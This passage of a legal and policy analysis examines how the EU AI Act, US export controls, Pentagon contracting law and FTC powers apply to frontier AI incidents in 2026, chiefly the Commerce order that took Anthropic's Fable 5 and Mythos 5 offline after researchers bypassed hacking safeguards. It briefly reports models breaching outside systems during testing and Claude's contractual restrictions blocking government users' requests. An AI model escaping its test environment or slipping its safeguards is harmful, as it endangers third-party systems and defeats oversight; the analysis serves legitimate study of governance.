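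The Act's wording partly supports each side. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will have high-impact capabilities, which may be long before release, so at least one duty begins during development. But a duty to report a model does not necessarily bring every test of it under the Act. The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission much, because neither company meant to test its models on other organizations' live systems. The defense would be weakest for any model already on sale in Europe when the company tested it.

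Timing could cause another dispute, because the incidents occurred before August 2, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Providers of newer models had, however, owed the underlying duties since August 2025. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor risk assessment had continued after August 2.

Even if the Act applies, withdrawing a model would be a poor remedy for this kind of incident. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was internal to OpenAI, and a company cannot withdraw a model it has never put on the market. An interim measure might block the model's release, but the company could keep testing it. A request for better isolation of test environments would address the problem more directly, unless the research exemption rules it out.

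The AI Office has more technical staff than California's or New York's laws guarantee, but not many for this work. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported before the August deadline that the office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported on July 31 that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If none of them were included in the earlier figure, the total would be about 180, but much of the office does other work. The scientific panel can help, although most of its members work in academia, according to a European Commission page.

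The July incidents did not test the power to designate a model below the threshold, because both companies' leading models are almost certainly above 10^25 operations. As of early December 2026, official sources recorded no such designation and no qualified alert. Some unofficial websites claim otherwise but offer no proof. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) reports that the Board discussed incidents on November 18. It does not mention a designation or an alert, and neither does the Commission's account of the scientific panel's meeting five days later.

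An alert could still exist without the public knowing, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish it. A designation would be harder to keep secret, because Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets. No official list appears to be public yet. Until the Commission publishes a designation decision, a developer whose model was trained with just under 10^25 operations has only the general criteria in Annex XIII for judging whether the model might be designated.

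## How the US took two AI models offline in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, and within hours the company had switched off its two most capable models for everyone. The department relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The European Commission has powers written for AI models, and no US statute gives officials a comparable power. By early December 2026, the Commission had not used its powers to take a model off the market.

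The models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend software against hackers. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, so Fable 5's safeguards were very important for preventing public misuse of the same abilities.

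### From release to shutdown and back

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary testing of frontier models |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for any foreign national's access, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 16 | Bloomberg publishes the letter |
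| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
| June 26 | The government approves access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order was a response to a report from Amazon researchers that they had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the letter placed both models under export controls for any location outside the United States and for foreign persons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a complaint described in TechRadar's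 *'Way out of line'*.

The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic did so because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A developer that already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, so the same letter might have much less effect on another company.

Commerce acted quickly. It imposed controls three days after the models' release and kept them in place for 18 days. By comparison, the health secretary took 94 days to suspend the diabetes drug phenformin after receiving a petition about it.

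### What an "is informed" letter does

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls an export by publishing a rule that applies to every company. It can act faster by privately notifying a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

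A chipmaker that receives a license requirement can hold back its next shipment while it applies for a license. Anthropic was serving customers continuously, so the requirement worked as an emergency order to stop.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that Commerce cited. One of them, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order applied to foreign nationals of every country, so Anthropic needed a license even to serve a Canadian accountant. Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

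The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. This fits a new AI model much better, but it still only allows Commerce to control exports. Neither provision depends on whether a product is dangerous to the public, as the "imminent hazard" test for pesticides and drugs does, and neither would cover a model that was dangerous only when Americans used it.

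### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable 5 ran on remote servers, so a user in Paris could send a prompt and receive an answer without the model's weights leaving those servers. Whether Commerce had authority over that exchange depends on what counts as an export.

Export rules cover sending an item out of the country and "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. For example, showing secret chip designs to a visiting foreign engineer in Texas can count as exporting them to the engineer's home country.

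A foreign employee who works directly with a model's weights probably receives technology in this sense. An ordinary user does not see the weights, the architecture or the source code. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

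Commerce could reply that ordinary access is enough to copy a model's abilities through distillation, as Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing. However, the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation seems a weak reason to treat every chat with a model as a controlled release.

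Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. An answer that gave a foreign user the information needed to develop a controlled hacking tool could qualify. To justify blocking all foreign access this way, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers. The letter also named the two models without mentioning particular answers.

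In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled US technology. The vote suggests many members doubted existing law covered such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency already has.

Commerce's case is therefore strongest for the weights, but controlling only the weights would not have affected public access. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein observes that these include some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. He nonetheless considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Harvard Law Review is more doubtful, and its reading of the existing rules seems more convincing as applied to ordinary users.

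Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the US government in Washington on June 23. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction. Its complaint argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5's answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions protects from control.

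No ruling in the case appears to be public. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which restored what the company had lost and probably left a judge little to decide. The legal question remains open, and Commerce could rely on the same theory again.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons, and Rozenshtein summarizes it. The table shows that account and Lutnick's later comments alongside Anthropic's two statements.

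| Point | Government's side | Anthropic's side | Undisputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the report | A partner that both sides trusted | Amazon researchers | Yes, in substance |
| Seriousness of the bypass | It could make a cyberweapon work | It was narrow and gave no ability unique to Mythos | No |
| Events before the order | Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused | Officials gave only verbal evidence of the problem | Not settled, and both could be true |
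| Quality of the safeguards | Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety | The safeguards were stronger than on any earlier model | No |
| Who lost access | The order was aimed at foreign nationals | Everyone lost access because Anthropic could not check nationality | Yes |
| What happened next | Two weeks of work brought Fable into "alignment" with US interests | The two sides worked together and Anthropic improved a safeguard | Yes, that they worked together |

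Anthropic also reports that several less capable models found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 also showed how to exploit one of the flaws, and Anthropic says all eight other models it names could do the same. One of them, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so a letter to an American company could not have kept it from foreign hackers. If these tests are right, taking Fable 5 offline removed very little of the danger described in the Amazon report.

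Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, examined its old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, that finding would be awkward for the department, which issued the order.

The government has a better argument if officials were worried about what the report implied. A bypass found within days of release is some evidence that others exist, and Anthropic had warned that someone would probably find a much broader one eventually. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with safeguards, so a broad bypass could have given the public Mythos-level hacking ability. But officials never published an estimate of how likely this was. Rozenshtein also reported that they had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking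 skills, which makes it harder to see a consistent concern about the danger.

An outsider cannot tell from the published record whether the order was a false alarm or made Anthropic close a gap it would otherwise have left open. By contrast, Califano's order against phenformin came with an estimate of monthly deaths that doctors could dispute in court.

### The terms on which access returned

Mythos 5 became available again first, on June 26, to a set of US organizations. It had fewer safeguards than the other model, so officials seem to have cared a good deal about who was using it. They lifted the controls on both models four days later.

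The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Lutnick confirmed the decision on X, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had trained an improved filter that it says blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests during routine coding. It also published these commitments to the government:

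- It will give designated officials early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to help with the testing.
- It will investigate significant bypasses and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
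- It will work with officials and other companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for frontier developers.

Anthropic describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it may not match exactly what Commerce required. Most of the commitments are also open to interpretation, since someone has to decide which bypasses are "significant" and which advances are substantial.

Commerce kept the option of restoring the controls. The technology site Noqta reports that Lutnick's letter reserved this right if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. No better source for the wording seems to be public. If the wording is accurate, the first condition is so broad that it hardly limits Commerce. Anthropic can comply with the second by meeting its commitments, but it could still lose access to its market under the first.

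Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The scale would consider how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the bypass in the June report would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same things. Such a scale could give officials and companies a common way to describe severity, but the companies designed it to guide their own responses, and it does not commit the government to anything.

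### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label

The June order came during another dispute between Anthropic and the government. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its contractual restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

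The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. The Pentagon formally applied the label on March 3 under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress wrote to keep an "adversary" from sabotaging sensitive military systems. The law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from those systems, but not forbid contractors to deal with the supplier on unrelated work. The government later conceded that the part of Hegseth's order forbidding such dealings had no basis in statute.

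Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the label was unlawful. The government had justified it only with a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The law also required officials to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record did not show which ones they had considered.

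Lin also found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The day after the Pentagon signed the formal designation, one of its under secretaries wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The message was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

The government did better under a different law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which the Pentagon had also used to exclude Claude. That law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a system. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's restrictions had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform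 as needed. It concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. An American company that openly insists on limits in a contract hardly resembles a saboteur, but it may still count as a person who restricts how a system works. The courts also disagreed about the constitutional questions. Lin thought Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before it lost its eligibility for contracts, while the appeals court found prompt notice afterward sufficient. Section 4713 lets an agency delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

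On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on November 20 that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

The Pentagon was choosing what the government itself would buy, which is a more familiar use of discretion than deciding what the public may use. Its label left Claude on sale to everyone else, apart from the ban on contractors. But the label damaged confidence in the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained that it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. Hegseth added to the doubt by publicly celebrating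 the export controls. However, Lin's finding of retaliation concerned February and March and does not prove that Commerce had the same motive in June.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, moved more slowly. In October, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to both companies in an inquiry that began over the summer. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

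The FTC is using its general power to examine unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer advertised a model as safely contained while its staff knew that it kept escaping, the FTC could call the advertising deceptive without a law about AI. The law is better suited to misleading claims about a risk than to the risk itself, because a developer that was frank about the danger would be harder to pursue for deception.

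An inquiry also gives a company time to answer before anyone restricts it. Anthropic has warned that this one could still bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. Subpoenas can therefore influence a company long before the FTC finds a violation, but they would not have stopped a dangerous model in June.

### Executive Order 14409 and a framework nobody can read

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which was supposed to give the government a more regular way of dealing with such models. The order directs agencies to protect government systems from AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

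McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for testing how good models are at hacking. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for developers. The government might get access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

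The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created such a system unless it invoked an existing statute or Congress passed a new one. Commerce then imposed a license requirement on two models under export law. This did not technically contradict the order, because Commerce relied on a separate authority, but it gave developers good reason to wonder how voluntary the program was.

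OpenAI launched its next release, GPT-5.6, on June 26 only to a small group of partners, and said that the government had requested this. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already concluded on June 26 that the voluntary program was in practice a system of compulsory approval. The two think tanks usually differ about regulation, so their agreement carries some weight. But neither can show that OpenAI would have refused the request if Commerce had never written to Anthropic.

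The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had not published it by October 13. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about the framework, including which models it covers and who has seen it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, which warns that officials could use secret terms to favor friendly companies or demand changes to a model's outputs.

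Keeping some of the tests secret is reasonable, because developers could game published tests and a detailed hacking test might help attackers. But officials could publish what kinds of result lead to a restriction, who decides, and how a company can object, without publishing the questions.

Even with a public threshold, a developer would know only whether the framework covers its model, and early testing does not show when the government will stop a model. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, but the government still issued the order because of a report that arrived afterward.

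### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). On December 3, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

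These steps could improve the evidence behind the next order. If outside auditors had examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, officials and Anthropic might have been able to argue from the same facts. Minimum standards would also give companies some idea of what the government expects. But because the commitments are voluntary, a bad audit alone would not give officials the legal power to stop a model. They would still have to look for that power in export law or another existing statute, unless Congress passes one of the bills now before it.

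Developers can predict the government's behavior somewhat better than they could in May. They know that officials want to see powerful models before release, may ask for a limited launch, and are willing to use export controls on a company that refuses. But they know much less about what result would make officials act. The hypothetical California developer, with its count at 43, could offer the government early access and follow every request, and it still couldn't find out whether 43 was already too high or whether officials might send it a letter within days of launch.

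## Predictability, due process and the danger of arbitrary use

Critics of broad powers to stop an AI model make three objections. Companies cannot plan around a standard if they cannot foresee how officials will apply it. Officials may restrict a company before it has had a fair chance to contest the facts, and they may use the power to punish opponents or favor friends. Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. An official could apply a secret trigger impartially to every developer, and companies still could not plan for it. She could also give months of notice before restricting a company because it had criticized her.

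### Planning around a vague standard

The premises of the planning objection are that developers commit money long before officials decide anything, and that words such as "imminent hazard" don't tell developers what officials will decide. Both were true in June 2026, when Anthropic had to take Fable 5 offline even though it had helped the government test its safeguards. Customers such as Legion LegalTech had even less warning and no part in the dispute.

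Banking law suggests that publishing criteria, the usual answer to this concern, achieves little when the criteria are loose. In 1966 Congress let regulators suspend a bank officer charged with a felony involving dishonesty, but did not say when they should. A federal court criticized the breadth of this discretion in 1976. Two years later Congress added the condition that keeping the officer in place might threaten depositors or public confidence in the bank. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), which recounts this history, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that this condition would easily be met whenever an officer was charged with such a crime. Such loose criteria hardly help anyone predict a decision, and mainly help a suspended officer know what to argue afterward.

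Precedent can make a loose standard more predictable. Suppose officials leave alone a model that takes control of 30 out of 100 simulated networks, stop one that takes control of 60, and publish their reasons for both decisions. Developers are then unsure only about models that score between 30 and 60. A decision about a model that scores 45 would halve that range, and a fourth decision could halve it again. Real models also differ in their safeguards and users, so officials would have to explain which facts had mattered. Other developers can't learn much from a confidential decision such as Commerce's letter to Anthropic.

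Defenders of discretion also point out that fixed rules can be arbitrary at the margin, as speed limits are. Putting a number in a rule might not restrain officials either. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about charges on phone companies, the majority imagined a law that let an agency collect any amount up to $5 trillion, which would leave the agency almost free to do as it liked. A law that let officials stop any model trained with more than 10^24 operations, for any reason, would have the same defect.

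This is a good argument against assuming that numbers are fair, but it does not rebut the planning objection, because a company can plan around an arbitrary line if it knows where the line is. Published decisions are the better reply, though they help only after officials have decided several cases, so the first developers to face the power would have to plan without them.

### When a hearing may come after the order

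The fairness objection assumes that officials sometimes get the facts wrong, that the company often has the information to correct them, and that a later hearing cannot fully repair the damage. US constitutional law accepts all this but does not always require a hearing before the government acts. The government must provide due process before or after it takes someone's property, and how much process is required depends on the circumstances.

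The leading test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his medical reports, decided that he was no longer disabled and ended the payments. He argued that he should have had a full hearing before they stopped. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest that the official action affects;
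- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedures, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the money and effort that further safeguards would take.

Eldridge lost. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court thought a mistake would usually hurt him less than it would hurt someone on welfare. The agency also relied on fairly routine medical reports, so a hearing was unlikely to make its decision much more accurate. But Eldridge had already received quite a lot of process. The agency had sent him its tentative conclusion with reasons, offered him access to its evidence and invited him to reply in writing. He could also have a full hearing later, and back payments if he won.

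The test is roughly that a safeguard is worth having if (*p* − *q*) × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of a mistaken order without the safeguard, *q* is the chance with it, *L* is the loss from a mistake, and *C* is the burden of the safeguard, including any harm done while officials wait. Judges don't calculate this, and they rarely have the numbers, but the inequality shows why a safeguard that imposes little burden can be worthwhile even if it prevents few mistakes.

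In an emergency, waiting can make *C* very large. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city inspectors seize and destroy food without a hearing if they considered it unfit to eat. The owner could sue afterward, and the inspectors would have to defend their judgment in court. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Court let inspectors immediately stop a mining operation that endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. It considered the statutory criteria specific enough to limit mistakes, and a mine operator who asked for temporary relief would get an answer within five days.

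*Mallen* concerned the president of a small bank in Iowa. A grand jury indicted him in December 1986 for making false statements, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation suspended him the next month without a hearing. The statute allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the procedure. It said officials may act before a hearing if an important public interest requires prompt action and there is "substantial assurance" that the action is not baseless. The indictment provided that assurance because it meant an independent body had found probable cause to believe he had committed a crime.

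The justices distinguished an earlier case, *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which racing officials had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on one of his horses. The officials could suspend him before a hearing, but he was as likely as not to serve the whole suspension before he got one, which violated due process. A short order can therefore require a faster hearing than a long one.

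### What the June order lacked

Anthropic had a large interest at stake, but it is less certain that the Constitution protected that interest. The government could argue that it had restricted only exports, over which it has wide authority, and that Anthropic cut off Americans on its own. But officials had left the company no time to build a nationality check.

The risk of a mistake was considerable. Amazon's researchers had provided some outside evidence, but no independent body had made a finding comparable to the grand jury's, and Anthropic says officials described the problem only verbally. Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, complains that there was no published threshold, no technical finding and no way to contest the order's scope. As Mozilla's chief technology officer, he had a practical interest in keeping such models available, because the Firefox team had used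 an earlier Mythos model to help fix 271 bugs in one release. But his complaint about procedure holds even if officials were right about the danger.

In the government's favor, a public model that helped people break into computer systems could do serious harm quickly. This justifies acting before a full hearing, but not necessarily acting without a short delay. Fable 5 had been public for about three days, so if the danger was roughly constant, another three hours would have increased the public's total exposure by about 4%.

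The table compares four safeguards that Commerce could have added. The delays are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Delay to the order | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A written summary of the evidence, sent with the letter | An hour or two | Anthropic could answer specific claims |
| A hearing within five days after the order | None | Commerce would have to defend the order by June 17 |
| A day for Anthropic to reply before the order | One day | Officials could learn of mistakes before the shutdown |
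| An independent test of the bypass | Several days | Both sides could argue from the same result |

The written summary would have taken officials the least time, since they presumably knew their reasons already, and they could have kept sensitive details confidential. The later hearing would have taken more staff time but would not have delayed the order. Without the summary, the hearing would have been much less useful.

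A day's wait is harder to justify. Suppose Anthropic's reply would have cut the chance of a mistaken order from 30% to 20%. A mistaken order would stop service for 18 days, so the reply would prevent 1.8 days of lost service on average. Waiting makes sense only if another day of public access would do less expected harm than losing 1.8 days of service. Officials who feared an attack on a hospital could reasonably have refused to wait.

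The lack of a prompt hearing afterward is the more serious fault. The controls lasted 18 days, longer than the horse trainer's suspension, and no hearing date appears in published accounts of the letter. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. A lawsuit would have been a poor substitute for a hearing, because a company that defeats a federal order in court usually gets it lifted but isn't paid for lost sales. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review, though courts can still hear constitutional claims.

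The Pentagon had much more time before it labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth met the company on February 24 and gave it until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept new contract terms. He did not say at the meeting that the company's models were unsafe or open to sabotage. President Trump announced the federal ban at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline. Judge Lin found a serious risk of error and no urgency that justified skipping notice. The three days could have been enough for a written allegation and a reply, but Hegseth used them for an ultimatum that did not tell Anthropic what it had to disprove.

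### Punishing opponents and favoring friends

Discretion to act against one company lets officials hurt a critic while citing a respectable reason. This objection assumes that some officials will want to do so and that outsiders will struggle to prove it. The Pentagon case supports both assumptions. Lin wrote that once the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, the only factor unique to Anthropic was "trust", and officials said they had lost trust partly because of the company's hostility in the press. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its models, on the theory that they were essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they were too dangerous to buy.

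A case about a dangerous model would be harder, because an official can dislike a developer that criticizes the government and still be right that its model is hazardous. If judges blocked every order against a critic, developers could protect themselves by criticizing the government.

Defenders of discretion can point to judicial review as a real protection against abuse, but it is slow and uncertain. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures in March. In August, according to the law firm Jones Walker, she made the injunction permanent and refused the government even a short pause. That final ruling came 177 days after the formal designation. In a parallel case under another law, a Washington appeals court declined in April to suspend the label, even though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails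 for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). That court sided with the government in September.

Favoritism is harder to bring to court, because a company that officials have spared will not sue. One remedy is to require officials who stop a model to list others with similar abilities and explain why they are leaving those alone. In June, officials might have had a good reason for controlling only Anthropic's models, such as weaker safeguards on Fable 5, but nobody required them to give it.

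Another remedy is to separate the finding from the decision, as in *Mallen*. An official might be allowed to stop a model only after independent testers had found that it had a specified dangerous capability. The official could still choose not to act against a favored developer, but would find it harder to invent a case against a disfavored one. The testers would need real independence. Krikorian says the administration told its own AI testing unit to stop publishing while it carried out the June order.

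A mandatory trigger would go further. The court that criticized the banking law in 1976 suggested that if an indictment led automatically to suspension, the officer might not need a hearing, because regulators would have nothing to decide. Greater discretion can therefore require more procedure, which takes up some of the time it was supposed to save. But a trigger does not eliminate favoritism. Legislators can set a threshold just above the size of a company they favor, and officials can be slow to check whether a company they favor has crossed it.

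### How vague a power US law allows

Congress may give an agency discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. As *Consumers' Research* explains, the statute must make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority, so that courts and the public can tell whether the agency has followed them. Broader powers require more guidance. The Court upheld a law that required regulators to collect "sufficient" money for phone subsidies, because other provisions specified whom the subsidies should help and which services they should cover.

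By that measure, a power to suspend a model that poses an imminent hazard would probably survive, especially if the statute listed factors such as the severity and likelihood of harm. The Court says it has almost always found enough guidance in the statutes it reviewed. A power to license the whole industry "in the public interest" would be riskier, although not clearly unlawful. The Yale Journal on Regulation points out that the main opinions stressed the link between the scope of a power and the guidance it needs, a link that lower courts may develop further. These limits apply to Congress. California's legislature would have to follow the state constitution on delegation and federal rules on due process.

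An agency must also show that the statute gives it the power it claims. Judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, a practice known as Chevron deference. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still conclude that Congress left a judgment to the agency, for instance by using the word "appropriate". Officials applying "imminent hazard" to a model's test results would therefore have more discretion than officials claiming that a chat with a model is an "export".

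According to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), the Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them. The export statute exempts Commerce from that act's provisions on review, so the department could argue that *Loper Bright* does not apply to the June order. A judge might well interpret "export" independently anyway, because officials have only the powers Congress gave them.

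Under the major questions doctrine, the executive cannot rely on an unclear law to do something of vast economic or political importance. Congress must clearly authorize it. The latest major ruling is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 2026). President Trump had set tariffs on goods from nearly every country under a 1977 emergency law that lets presidents "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the law did not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and two others relied partly on the doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies, while the other three in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

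Roberts also considered it significant that no president had used the law to impose tariffs in half a century. The June order was similarly novel, but it affected two models for less than three weeks, whereas the government had projected that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion. Congress also clearly gave Commerce the power to control exports, so the stronger challenge is the narrower argument that using a hosted model is not an export. If Commerce treated such use as an export in order to require licenses for every frontier model, the major questions argument would become much stronger.

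Congress could avoid most of this by expressly authorizing officials to order a developer to suspend an AI model. The law could still define the grounds for suspension by a standard rather than a numerical threshold.

### Acting on incomplete evidence in the EU

EU law deals with similar concerns through two general principles. Legal certainty requires rules to be clear enough for people to foresee their effects. Proportionality requires a measure to suit its purpose, go no further than necessary and avoid excessive burdens. EU law also recognises the precautionary principle, which lets authorities protect the public before scientists have established that a risk is real.

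The EU's Court of First Instance explained how much evidence this takes in *Pfizer* (case T-13/99). Segnana (2002) analyzes the case in *The Precautionary Principle*. Farmers were feeding animals virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to people, who might need related antibiotics. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk in Denmark and thought Danish data did not justify a ban. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in December 1998. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, sued.

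Pfizer lost in September 2002. The court held that officials do not need conclusive evidence that a risk is real or serious, but cannot act on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow, normally from independent experts. They may reject the experts' conclusion if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. How much risk society should accept is a political decision, and judges will overturn it only for a manifest error.

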